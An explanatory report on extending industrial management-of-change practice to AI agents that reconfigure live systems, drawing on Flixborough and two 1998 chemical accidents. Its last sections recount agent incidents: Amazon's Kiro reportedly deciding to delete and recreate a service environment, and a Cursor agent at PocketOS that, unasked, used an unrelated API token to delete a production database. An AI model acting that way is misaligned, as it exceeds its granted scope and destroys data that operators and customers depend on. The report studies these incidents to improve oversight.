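# Management of change for AI agents that reconfigure running systems

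## What management of change is, and what agents now alter

Management of change (MOC) is a plant's procedure for reviewing, authorising and recording a change before making it. Chemical plants and refineries depend on it because a modification that looks harmless to the person making it can defeat a safeguard that someone else designed years earlier. Investigators traced several disasters, including the 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England, to changes that nobody had properly reviewed. In the United States, the law requires this procedure.

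AI agents now make changes too. They restart cloud services, publish new versions of websites and, at one laboratory in California, move magnets on a particle accelerator while it runs. These are all running systems, meaning plants, services or networks that people depend on while somebody alters them. Process-safety law does not cover most of them, so applying its rules to agents is an inference, and an unreliable one without a clear understanding of what the rules require.

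### The rule in a chemical plant

The rule is 29 CFR 1910.119, the process safety management standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. With a few exceptions, it applies to processes that involve listed chemicals above set quantities, or 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid in one location. As of August 2026, paragraph (l) of the government's online text, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires employers to have written procedures for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and for facility changes that affect a covered process.

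The rule covers nearly every change. The one exemption is a replacement in kind, defined as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". Replacing a worn steel valve with another that meets the same specification requires no MOC, but fitting a brass valve where the specification calls for steel does. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* uses the switch from steel to brass as an example of a subtle change that a maintenance department makes without thinking of it as a change.

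Before the brass valve goes in, the procedure has to deal with five matters:

1. The technical basis for the change. Why brass, and will it stand up to the fluid, pressure and temperature in that line?
2. The effect on safety and health, which here means asking what escapes, and onto whom, if the valve fails.
3. Changes to operating procedures.
4. The time period. A temporary change has authorisation for a stated period only, after which someone must remove it or review it again.
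5. Authorisation: whose approval the change needs.

Before start-up, the employer must also inform and train the workers who operate the process, along with any maintenance and contract workers whose tasks the change affects. If the change makes the operating procedures or the "process safety information" out of date, the employer must update them. The process safety information is a file that holds the process chemistry, the piping diagrams, the materials of construction, the design of the relief system and the safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature and pressure. It serves as the plant's baseline, the recorded and approved state against which people measure later changes. If nobody updates it, the next reviewer will judge the next change against an outdated description of the plant.

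The safe limits in that file, known as the operating limits, are the range of values within which engineers have shown the system to be safe to run. They also distinguish running a plant from changing it. An operator may freely raise or lower a temperature within the limits, but according to OSHA's guidance, any operation outside them needs review and approval under the written MOC procedure, even if nobody has physically altered the equipment.

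Paragraph (l) does not specify who reviews a change. *Introduction to Management of Change*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes the usual division of labour. One person requests the change. Qualified people, normally independent of the requester, look for ways it could raise the risk and may suggest further protections. A third party outside the review team often gives the final approval. OSHA's guidance accepts a checklist and one authorised reviewer for a minor, well-understood change, and suggests a formal hazard evaluation, with approvals from operations, maintenance and safety departments, for a complex one. Paragraph (l) has no separate procedure for emergency changes, which go ahead under a shortened review because waiting looks more dangerous.

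Fitters may not build what the reviewers approved, so paragraph (i) of the same rule requires a pre-startup safety review (PSSR). This is a check, after a change is built and before the equipment runs, that the change matches its design and that procedures and people are ready. It applies to new facilities, and to modified ones when the modification is significant enough to alter the process safety information. That information includes materials of construction, so the brass valve would probably qualify.

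The PSSR must confirm four things before any highly hazardous chemical enters the process: construction and equipment match the design specifications; safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place and adequate; a new facility has had a process hazard analysis (a systematic study of what could go wrong) and has dealt with its recommendations, while a modified facility has met the MOC requirements; and every employee involved in operating the process has completed training. The third item links the PSSR to MOC, since a plant with unfinished MOC work cannot properly start up.

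The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule, 40 CFR 68.75, and covers pre-startup review in section 68.77. The wording in the eCFR is almost identical to OSHA's, with "stationary source" in place of "facility". EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), signed in February, proposes several amendments to the wider programme that contains both sections.

### How an agent gets the power to alter a system

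An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. For management of change, the tools matter more than the model. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that directly modify something outside the agent, such as a file, a bank balance or a drone's course. A call to a tool of the third kind is a write action. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads that were of such tools rose from 27% to 65%. Downloads show what developers installed, but they are weaker evidence of what the agents then did.

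To change a running system, an agent needs a tool, a credential (an account or key that the target system accepts), and a write path (a route by which its command reaches the live system). If any of the three is missing, the agent can only produce text.

Cloud operations show all three. Microsoft sells an agent, Azure SRE Agent, that investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. Its credential is a "managed identity", its own account, which has read-only access until an administrator grants it more. Its tool is Azure's ordinary command line, and the write path runs from there to the customer's live resources. In Microsoft's worked example, an alert reports that a service is using 94% of its memory. The agent checks the recent history, finds no new deployment, finds that a restart fixed a similar problem in January, and proposes another. A human approves, the agent restarts the service,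 and memory use falls to 42%. A restart doesn't change the configuration, but the agent can also resize a virtual machine or grant access roles. Microsoft blocks it from running delete commands.

Microsoft's design requires both permission and approval, as separate conditions. In Review mode the agent must ask before each write action. In Autonomous mode it acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for incidents on production systems, the ones customers use, but also suggests watching the agent for two to four weeks and then switching to Autonomous for the patterns that the team consistently approves. This closely resembles what IT service management calls a standard change and this report calls a pre-approved change, a type of change that people review once and then allow repeatedly under stated conditions. However, approving a series of individual cases is not the same as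 reviewing the type. According to Microsoft, an agent whose own account lacks the rights for an action can temporarily use a person's rights if a user with the right administrator role authorises it.

Industrial process control is the setting where the OSHA rule itself could apply. Public accounts of language-model agents writing to a chemical plant's controls are hard to find, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose an agent has an engineer's login to the control system, a tool for editing alarm settings and a network connection that carries the edit to the live controller. A high-temperature alarm keeps sounding during normal running, and the agent raises its threshold by five degrees. OSHA's guidance counts "computer program revisions and changes in alarms and interlocks" among equipment changes. (An interlock is a device that automatically stops equipment or blocks an unsafe action.)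 Paragraph (l) places its duty on the employer and contains no exception for changes made by software, so the agent's edit probably needs the same review as a technician's. If the agent had instead lowered the temperature slightly, within the operating limits, it would have made a change that an operator may make without MOC.

*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes an agent in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that supplies X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations. A user asked it in four sentences to find the range over which certain magnet arrays had moved in the past three days, then write a script to sweep each array through that range and back while measuring the beam size. The agent picked the right variables out of more than 10,000 control channels, wrote the script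 and ran it on the live machine. This job would normally take an expert a few hours to prepare and carry out. A human must explicitly approve every machine control step, and the software enforces safe operating limits.

Those boundaries are important because the agent took the range for its sweep from the machine's recent operation, and a machine can run outside its operating limits for three days.

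### How often agents make changes

A plant's changes are separate, planned events, each with a request, a review and a date. AIChE advises sites with many changes to write more specific procedures and assign more people, which is sensible when the number of changes doubles.

Agents raise it by more than that, though the available figures measure different things and none is an exact count of changes to running systems. The most familiar figure comes from Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications. In June 2026 Vercel announced that six months earlier coding agents had triggered "fewer than three percent" of deployments to its infrastructure, and that "Agents now account for more than half." A deployment is a new version of a site or application, built and placed on a server. Vercel still put the share above 50% in September, and has also reported a 28-fold rise over 12 months in the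 number of deployments that its developers' agents trigger.

Many of these deployments never reach the public. According to Vercel's *Environments*, the platform by default creates a "preview", a test copy that leaves the live site alone, whenever someone opens a pull request (a proposed change to the code) or sends code to any branch other than the production one. The June statement does not separate previews from live releases. *The Rollback Is the Product*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), makes the same point and reports that Vercel's chief executive put the total at around six million deployments a day. If that is right, agents start more than three million deployments a day across all of Vercel's customers, and an unknown fraction of these change something that users see. The figure is therefore good evidence about who begins a change but weak evidence about how many live systems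 agents change. Vercel does say, however, that an agent on its platform can write code, check a preview and ship to production "all without human intervention".

Microsoft's figures come from live services, but they count incidents rather than write actions. *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that the agent runs on more than 3,000 of the company's internal services, where it has processed over 1.5 million incidents and resolved up to half of them without a human. That averages about 500 incidents per service, over a period the company does not give. One incident might involve several write actions, or none if the alarm was false.

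The accelerator best illustrates what "hundreds a day" means in practice. The sweep had 30 points in each direction, so each magnet array received roughly 60 new settings. The script waited five seconds after each one and spent about a second measuring, so each array took about six minutes, plus travel time. Five arrays would mean 300 write actions in little more than half an hour. A plant engineer filling in a form for one valve doesn't have to decide what counts as a change, but here the same work could be recorded as 300 changes, as five, or as a single run of the script.

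Most agent actions are mild. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million tool calls, including those that only read data, by agents running on the company's models. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. These figures are estimates because Anthropic's own model made the judgements, often with little view of the surrounding system.

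Software teams tolerate this pace in large part because their changes are reversible. They can use a staged rollout, applying a change to a small part of a system first and widening it only if measurements stay good. If measurements turn bad, they can attempt a rollback, which returns the system to its state before the change. Neither method helps much once an email has gone to a customer, which is Anthropic's example of an irreversible act. An irreversible act calls for a compensating action, a further action that offsets its effect, such as sending a correction.

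People were also less involved in harder tasks. In the same data, they had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic thinks one likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

MOC has the same weakness, at least in the parts that take people's time. An independent reviewer has to read the technical basis, a shift crew has to complete training before start-up, and an engineer has to correct the diagram. At five minutes each, reading 300 proposed changes takes 25 hours. Other parts seem to work at any pace. For example, a written operating limit is as useful against the thousandth change as against the first. Which parts of MOC work only because changes are few and slow?

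## What accident investigations found about unreviewed changes

Accident investigations can show what people missed when they changed a plant without a proper review, and how much time they would have needed to notice it. The Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975) is the report of a Court of Inquiry that sat for 70 days and heard 173 witnesses, and most of it concerns a single badly designed pipe. In two smaller American accidents, both in 1998, workers did a job in an unusual way but installed no new pipe.

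### The bypass at Flixborough

The works, near Scunthorpe, belonged to Nypro, which made caprolactam, the raw material for a type of nylon. One stage of the process blew air through cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, at 155°C and a pressure of 8.8 kg/cm², about eight and a half times atmospheric pressure. Cyclohexane boils at about 80°C at atmospheric pressure, so much of any large leak would turn to vapour at once. Six reactors stood in a row, each 14 inches lower than the last so that the liquid ran downhill through them. Short pipes 28 inches wide joined each reactor to the next. Each pipe had a bellows, a corrugated steel section that lets it lengthen and shorten as its temperature changes.

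On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found Reactor 5 leaking from a crack about six feet long and shut the plant down. Managers and engineers met the next morning and decided to remove Reactor 5, run a pipe from Reactor 4 to Reactor 6, and restart with five reactors. According to the Court's reconstruction, only the area engineer was seriously worried about restarting before anyone knew why Reactor 5 had cracked or whether the others were cracking too. Everyone considered the bypass "a routine plumbing job", and nobody noticed that its two ends would be at different heights.

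A good mechanical engineer would probably have noticed, but Nypro no longer had one with enough standing. The works engineer had left early in the year, and the colleague covering the post had an electrical background. The general works manager and the managing director were both chemical engineers. Nypro knew about the gap and had told its engineers that they could call a Mr Hughes, who worked for a subsidiary of the National Coal Board, one of Nypro's owners. Nobody saw a reason to call him. Hughes told the Court that, if asked, he would have insisted on inspecting the other reactors before any restart.

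The openings were 28 inches across, and the widest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Nypro's staff checked that a 20-inch pipe could carry the flow and that a straight one could hold the pressure, but then they welded three lengths of it into a dog-leg. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. They did not consult the British Standard or the bellows manufacturer's guide, which explained, with diagrams, that two bellows must not sit out of line in the same pipe unless the pipe has adequate support. Four scaffold poles supported the assembly while fitters bolted it together and later while it was in operation, but nothing held it down or stopped it from moving sideways. The area engineer had sketched a proper support, anchored to the reactor plinth, but nobody built it and he did not pursue it.

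Staff then tested the pipe with nitrogen at 9 kg/cm². The plant's safety valves opened at 11, so the pressure could in principle rise well above anything the bypass had experienced. This was a test for leaks, and it revealed little about strength. The British Standard called for a test with water, at a pressure that here would have exceeded 11 kg/cm². The Court thought that such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and so prevented the disaster. (A burst under compressed gas is far more violent than one under water. If the pipe had failed during the test that Nypro did carry out, it might have killed someone then.)

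The plant was running again by 4 a.m. on 1 April, less than five days after the leak. The bypass gave no trouble for two months, although one witness saw it lift slightly off its poles under pressure. Just before 4.53 p.m. on Saturday 1 June, while the plant was again starting up after a shutdown, the bypass tore loose and left a 28-inch hole in the reactor on each side. The vapour cloud exploded with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT. The offices would have been full on a weekday, but the explosion still killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and damaged 1,821 houses.

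The Court cleared everyone involved of knowingly taking a risk. It believed they had overlooked the danger because they wanted to restart production. This is more troubling than recklessness, because almost any competent team with a broken plant could make the same mistake.

### Why the bellows failed

Pressure inside a pipe pushes on its ends as well as its walls. At working pressure, the thrust on each bellows was about 38 tonnes. In the original layout, the bellows joined neighbouring reactors in a straight line and had to absorb little except lengthening and shortening. The dog-leg put one bellows higher than the other, so the two thrusts acted in opposite directions along different lines and tended to rotate the pipe. This pushed the bellows sideways, and bellows of this type can't take a sideways load. The pressure also tended to fold the pipe at its welded corners. Nobody at Nypro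 had calculated either effect.

Experiments for the inquiry showed that the bellows could "squirm", the engineers' word for bulging suddenly and permanently out of line. Squirm alone did not open a hole, but the pipe could then jack-knife at its lower corner and rip out the bellows at both ends. One expert estimated that at 160°C, squirm had a low probability of leading to jack-knifing at 9.1 kg/cm², an even chance at 9.7 and a high probability at 10.4. All of these pressures are below the 11 kg/cm² at which the safety valves opened, so the pipe could fail first.

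During start-up, operators shut certain valves and heated the cyclohexane, which raised the pressure. At least one technician habitually let it reach 9.1 or 9.2 kg/cm² before venting the excess, while others vented sooner. The Department of Employment report stresses that this habit was harmless on the original plant, because the safety valves would have dealt with anything serious. With the bypass in place, it took the pressure to the edge of the range in which the pipe could fold.

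On the morning of 1 June the pressure reached about 9.2 and nothing happened, but the reactors on either side of the bypass were still well below working temperature. Start-up depended on nitrogen, which was scarce that day, so the operators had a reason to vent as little as possible. The Court thought it quite possible that the afternoon shift reached the same pressure when the metal was much hotter. The insulation also contributed, because staff had wrapped the bypass only after the April start-up and it now ran hotter than it had then.

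In today's terms, the bypass had lowered the plant's operating limits and the operators went on working to the old ones. The Court rejected any suggestion that they were at fault. Mundy, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, is slightly more critical of them, noting that some technicians had departed from the written start-up method and that such changes need managing too. That may be right, but a review of this practice before April 1974 would have correctly found it safe. Only someone who looked at the pipe and the practice together could have seen the problem, so a reviewer of the bypass needed to know how the shifts actually started the plant as well as what the manual said.

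The crack in Reactor 5 that started these events came from an earlier improvisation, when staff sprayed the reactor with cooling water to dilute small leaks of cyclohexane. The water contained nitrates from a chemical treatment, and nitrates can crack steel under stress. Nypro's management did not know this, and the Court suspected that other companies didn't either. Mundy asks whether a review of the cooling water would have caught the danger, and suggests that it might have taken a chemist who knew what was in the water and an engineer who knew how steel corrodes, both looking at the same proposal. This is a fair doubt about MOC in general, since a reviewer can only find a hazard that somebody in the review knows about.

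### The rival explanation

Investigators also found a 50-inch split in an 8-inch pipe that ran just behind the reactors. An adviser to Nypro and two experts hired by its insurers argued that this pipe burst first and that a small explosion from its leak knocked down the bypass.

Their theory started from two loose bolts on a valve, and the Court accepted that the bolts had probably been loose before the disaster. For the theory to hold, several things then had to happen without anyone noticing. Fluid had to leak into the insulated aluminium box around the valve, either slowly for a month or more or suddenly through a blown gasket. It had to catch fire, and the flame had to shoot out of one end of the box and heat a bend in the pipe until the steel gave way.

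The Court examined these steps one at a time and likened the whole sequence to balancing ten billiard balls on top of one another. The box had several openings, so flames would have come out of all of them. Aluminium melts at about 650°C, so the fire would soon have destroyed the box meant to direct it. The Court thought somebody would have seen the fire within 20 minutes, and to burst the bend in that time the steel had to reach about 925°C. One of the theory's supporters said the steel could reach 900°C at most, and at that temperature a burst would take about 100 minutes. Under questioning, he also agreed that a sprinkler sensor less than two feet from the flame, set to go off at 68°C, would most likely have done so.

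The inquiry acknowledged that its own explanation was also fairly improbable. Failure of the bypass was unlikely at the pressures it assumed, but the 8-inch theory required a long series of unlikely events. The explosion had destroyed the control-room records and killed everyone who could have said what the pressure was. The dispute matters less for management of change than its length in the report suggests, because both sides agreed that the large vapour cloud came from the broken bypass. If the 8-inch theory were right, something else would have had to trigger the failure of the unreviewed pipe.

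The Court recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain any modification to the same standard as the original plant. It also wanted a competent person to inspect and test a pressure system after any significant modification and before it went back into use, a recognisable forerunner of the PSSR. The phrase "management of change" came later, but Turney (2014) notes in *Flixborough* that the first issue of a new safety bulletin, published within months of the explosion, contained a call for a formal check on every plant modification, however small. Turney believes that such a system, together with the Court's measures, would "almost certainly" have prevented the disaster.

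### Two improvised jobs in 1998

*Management of Change*, an August 2001 bulletin from the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes two accidents in which people changed how they did a job.

On 24 November 1998, a storm cut off electricity and steam at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington. The refinery had a delayed coker, a unit that turns heavy, tarry oil into lighter fuels and leaves behind coke, a coal-like solid, in drums several storeys high. Operators normally cool a full drum with steam and then water before opening it. One drum was only about 7% full when the power failed. Steam came back about 12 hours later, but by then tar had blocked the pipe that fed it into the drum.

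A similar incident had happened in 1996. Staff had put water into a partly filled drum, and when they opened it, a torrent of water, heavy oil and coke poured out. An internal team recommended writing a procedure for partly filled drums, but nobody completed it. The supervisor in 1998 knew about the earlier incident, so he ruled out water and left the drum to cool overnight. In the morning, he and the operators met without an engineer present to decide what to do. The bottom of the drum felt cool, and sensors on its outer surface read about 230°F, compared with about 800°F for a typical full drum. They decided to inject some steam through a hose and open the drum.

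They took precautions, keeping the number of people nearby to a minimum and having the workers who undid the bolts wear breathing apparatus in case the weak flow of steam had left toxic compounds in the tar. But only the tar against the walls had cooled. It insulated the core, where the remaining heat was still breaking the oil down into hot vapour under pressure. When the operator lowered the bottom cover, the vapour rushed out and caught fire, killing the supervisor, an operator and four contractors. The drum had stood for less than two days, and according to the Chemical Safety Board, a heat-transfer calculation would have shown that it needed weeks to cool.

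Six weeks earlier, a reactor had exploded at CONDEA Vista's detergent-chemicals plant in Baltimore. The plant used to add its catalyst, aluminium chloride, directly to the reactor. About three months before the explosion, it began making the catalyst inside the reactor from powdered aluminium instead. The powder was denser and the stirrer couldn't mix it properly, particularly because staff had at first added too much. Sludge settled at the bottom and plugged the outlet.

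Here the staff did bring in experts. A chemist added water to a sample of the sludge, which gave off heat and an acid gas. An engineer estimated how much heat the whole reactor might release. They recommended water anyway, eight parts to one and as fast as possible, so that the surplus would absorb the heat. The measured temperature rose by 5 to 10°C, then levelled off, and both went home. But the sensor was in a stagnant length of pipe and did not show how hot the reactor was.

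The shift supervisor then telephoned the process supervisor, who had not been at the plant that day, and suggested a short burst of steam at the blocked outlet. The process supervisor agreed. The night shift received a one-line instruction to clear the plug with steam and had a brief conversation at the handover. The night supervisor took the instruction to mean continuous steam. Minutes after an operator turned on the steam, it reacted with the aluminium and aluminium chloride in the sludge, and the reactor blew up. The explosion injured four people, none of whom was standing right beside the reactor, and caused about $13 million of damage.

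The Chemical Safety Board stressed in its bulletin that neither job was an emergency that called for a rapid decision. The drum could have stood for weeks, and the other plant was already shut down for maintenance. The Board concluded that MOC should cover abnormal situations and departures from normal procedure as well as new equipment. It recommended a "variance procedure", which the industry's own guidance had described in 1989. Under this procedure, anyone who wants to depart from normal practice explains what they plan to do, why, for how long and with what precautions, and a manager senior enough for the risk approves it in writing.

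The bulletin states that a more structured approach could have avoided both accidents. That is easy to accept for Equilon, where one calculation would have settled the question. It is harder to accept for CONDEA Vista, where a chemist and an engineer had already done a test and a calculation and still came up with a plan that the investigators considered hazardous. The gas could escape freely in the laboratory, but the reactor was much more enclosed and held far more material. The plan also relied on pouring the water in quickly and without interruption. A formal hazard analysis might have caught these problems, but it would have needed people willing to disagree with two colleagues who had done the calculation.

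### Five kinds of failure

The three accidents have similarities, even though one involved a pipe, one a drum and one a blocked outlet. The table sorts what went wrong into five types.

| Type of failure | Flixborough | Equilon | CONDEA Vista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change not recognised | Managers took the bypass for plumbing | Staff saw an awkward operating job | Steam looked like one more way to clear a plug |
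| Expertise missing | No senior mechanical engineer | No engineer at the meeting | The chemist and engineer had gone home before the decision on steam |
| Effect not calculated | Thrust on the bellows | Time for the core to cool | Heat estimated for water, apparently not for steam |
| Test inadequate | Leak test below safety-valve pressure | Temperature read at the drum's surface | Small open sample; badly placed sensor |
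| Instruction not passed on | Sketch of the supports never acted on | Procedure recommended in 1996 never completed | "Short burst" missing from the note |

Some of these entries are debatable. For instance, the missing procedure at Equilon could equally count as a failure to learn from an earlier incident. The first type tends to lead to the others, because people who don't think they are changing anything have no reason to call an expert, and without the expert nobody knows which calculation to do.

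*Management of Change* (2017), a bulletin from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, has a similar list. It includes failing to spot that a change might raise the risk, assessing the risk badly, and not carrying out what the assessment recommended. It also lists two faults in the design of the procedure. Some sites leave whole types of change out of MOC, especially temporary changes and changes to procedures or staffing, and some don't apply it during phases such as start-up or decommissioning.

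The bulletin counts the loss of key personnel as a change that needs managing, and after the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery the Chemical Safety Board recommended requiring MOC reviews for organisational changes. OSHA's paragraph (l) does not mention staff departures. Turney thinks that even a modern procedure might have missed the resignation at Flixborough, because a company doesn't propose a resignation, so nobody fills in a change form.

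Most of the missing checks would have taken little time. Reading the bellows guide would have taken an afternoon at most, and an engineer with the right data could presumably have estimated the cooling of the drum in a day. The exception was inspecting the other reactors at Flixborough, which would have kept the plant shut for several days. The Court found that skipping this inspection did not directly cause the disaster, since no other reactor failed. But it thought the delay would have helped indirectly, because the bypass would not have been a rush job and somebody would probably have had time to see that it posed an engineering problem at all.

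Part of the benefit of a slow review may therefore come from the delay itself. Whether this applies to AI agents is an inference, and it could go either way. An agent can work out the thrust on a bellows in seconds, and it won't be tired or anxious to restart production. That helps with the third row of the table, but not with the first unless something prompts the agent or its supervisor to ask whether the pipe is just a plumbing job.

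### How often unreviewed changes cause accidents

The Joint Research Centre says a "vast portion" of chemical accidents resulted from a failure to screen or analyse a proposed change, but it doesn't give a number. Attempts to count these accidents have produced very different figures.

The lowest figure comes from the Commission's accident database, eMARS. Laughland (2018), in *Practical experience with Management of Change*, searched the 891 reports it then held, using a wide range of search words and reading more than 100 entries individually. Only four were explicitly about MOC, or fewer than one in 200. Laughland found this hard to believe and blamed the poor quality of the entries. That seems right, since a search like this will miss a report that records a burst pipe but not who changed the pipe. Laughland interpreted all four as cases where the site had used no MOC procedure, although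 the summary of one, a leak from a valve flange, describes it only as an "MoC issue".

American studies mostly draw on investigations by the Chemical Safety Board, which are more thorough. Primatech's *Causes of Process Safety Incidents* summarises a 2016 analysis of 68 of these investigations. Process changes were in the second tier of problems, below non-routine work, safeguards, siting and procedures. The summary gives no separate percentage for changes, but the problems it lists each occurred in between 13% and 64% of incidents. The average incident had five problems, so a change was rarely the only one.

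Wang, Henriksen and colleagues (2021), in *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents*, studied 79 incidents using Board investigations and companies' internal reports. Design, preventive maintenance and safeguards ranked highest among their nine leading factors, which did not include management of change (MOC). They also mention an earlier study in which MOC was a common factor, but it covered only ten chemical-plant accidents worldwide.

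The most recent count covers less serious events. *From Reports to Insights* (Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues, 2026) classified 81 incidents between March 2020 and January 2025 that the Board had summarised but not fully investigated. Each incident was assigned one primary factor out of 18. Equipment condition was the primary factor in 22 incidents, human and organisational factors in 19, and operating procedures in 11. The other factors, including MOC, together accounted for the remaining 29.

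These figures depend heavily on how each accident is labelled, so they don't necessarily show that the Joint Research Centre exaggerated. If Flixborough had to go under a single heading, it could be "design", "human and organisational factors", "pre-startup safety review" or "management of change". Al-Douri and colleagues say in their definition of design that later modifications often introduce unintended hazards, so an unreviewed modification could reasonably be counted under design. The Equilon fire might well go under operating procedures.

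Inspections give a somewhat better idea of whether plants follow the rule. OSHA inspected American refineries between 2007 and 2011, after the Texas City explosion, and 92 of its citations under the process safety standard (9%) were for MOC. According to Laughland, 39 of the 92 were for failing to establish or implement an MOC system. Wang and colleagues also found MOC among the five most-cited parts of the standard at chemical manufacturers. However, citations only record breaches of a rule, and most breaches don't lead to an explosion.

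A more basic problem with all the accident counts is that they also leave out unreviewed changes that did no harm, because investigators see only the changes that failed. There may be very many of these harmless changes. If Nypro had replaced the bypass in May 1974, no one outside the company would have heard of it.

None of these studies gives the share of all changes that went unreviewed, and without it, accident counts can't show how much reviews help. Suppose that 80 out of every 100 accidents caused by changes followed an unreviewed change. If 80% of all changes at those plants went unreviewed, then reviewed and unreviewed changes led to accidents at the same rate, and the reviews made no visible difference. If only 10% went unreviewed, an unreviewed change was 36 times as likely to end in an accident: (80 ÷ 10) ÷ (20 ÷ 90). Even with the actual share, the comparison would be rough,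 because plants presumably review their riskiest changes most carefully, which would make reviews look less useful than they are.

A chemical plant would also probably struggle to collect this number, because people who skip the procedure leave no form. Some skip it because they don't recognise a change, and others because they find it too slow. In Laughland's interviews at industrial sites, staff complained about the number of signatures and said they just wanted to get the job done. Mundy also warns that people may try to bypass an inefficient MOC process. In principle, collecting the number is easier with agents, because their write actions go through software tools that can log every action, reviewed or not. An operator who kept those logs could count the harmless changes as well as the harmful ones.

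## How changes made by AI agents have gone wrong

Most public knowledge of changes made by AI agents comes from those that did harm, as is also true of changes at industrial plants. Two incidents are worth following step by step because people close to them have described what the agent was doing and what access it had. Researchers have also tried to count such failures in four ways, and at first the results seem too different to be about the same technology.

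### The Amazon outage

In mid-December 2025, there was an interruption to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers what they are spending. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make. Kiro had determined that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", which presumably means the cloud resources that the service ran on.

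Nobody has published the instruction Kiro received. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", so the job was probably a repair. Employees said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. A change like this would normally need a second person's approval, but this one went ahead without it.

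The danger in deleting and rebuilding an environment is the interval when the old one is gone and customers are waiting for the new one. Cloud engineers often recreate an environment from its written definition, and the result should match what was there before, so someone who looked only at the end state might take the change for a replacement in kind.

Amazon publicly rejected the newspaper's account. It said the event was brief and "extremely limited", affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It blamed a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job, and said the same issue could arise with any developer tool or manual action. According to a fuller statement in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the event occurred in one of the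 company's two regions in mainland China. AWS also told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, and that an engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected".

The two accounts are largely compatible, since the role made the deletion possible and the agent chose to carry it out. Amazon neither confirms nor denies the deletion in its statement. The company is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but that doesn't mean a person would have. It also hasn't said whether Kiro asked for authorisation and got it, or whether somebody had configured it not to ask.

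A smaller dispute concerns a second outage, which employees linked to an older assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon told the Financial Times that "in both instances" the cause was user error, and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its later statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The two statements are consistent if the second event happened in an internal system outside AWS.

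Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access. A second reader can catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's, so The Decoder's objection that this fits poorly with blaming user error is weak. More importantly, The Stack noticed that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a colleague approves an engineer's access in the morning and the engineer's agent then makes 50 write actions, the colleague has reviewed the permission but none of the changes.

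### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. A coding agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026, according to entry 1469 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote a first-hand account within about a day and a half, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab wrote one from the side of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

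The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a disk that holds a service's data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched the machine for a credential and found an API token, a long password that lets one program send commands to another, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single request, which deleted the volume holding the live database in nine seconds.

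Several checks could have stopped this, one of which was the scope of the token. Crane complains that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, for a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. This token had access to the whole account. Even a narrower token could presumably have deleted the live database. As Abdelwahab describes them, the narrower tokens limit where a token works, not which operations it allows, and a token for managing the live site's domains has to work on the live site.

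Railway also waits 48 hours before erasing a volume that a person deletes on its dashboard, and the person can undo the request. The older route that the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since extended the delay to requests from programs.

The simplest check would have been to look up which environment was using the volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not verified this. Crane presents the text as a confession. The explanation is plausible but weak evidence of what happened inside the model, because a language model will produce a reason when asked, whether or not that reason affected what it did. The safety rule that the agent quoted as one it had broken is also narrower than Crane implies. It forbids destructive "git commands" (git is a program for tracking versions of code), and a request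 to Railway to erase a disk is not one, although a sensible employee would have understood that the rule's purpose covered it too.

The volume's backups were deleted with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway also kept off-site copies in case of disaster, and Abdelwahab reports that it eventually recovered all the data.

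### What people report

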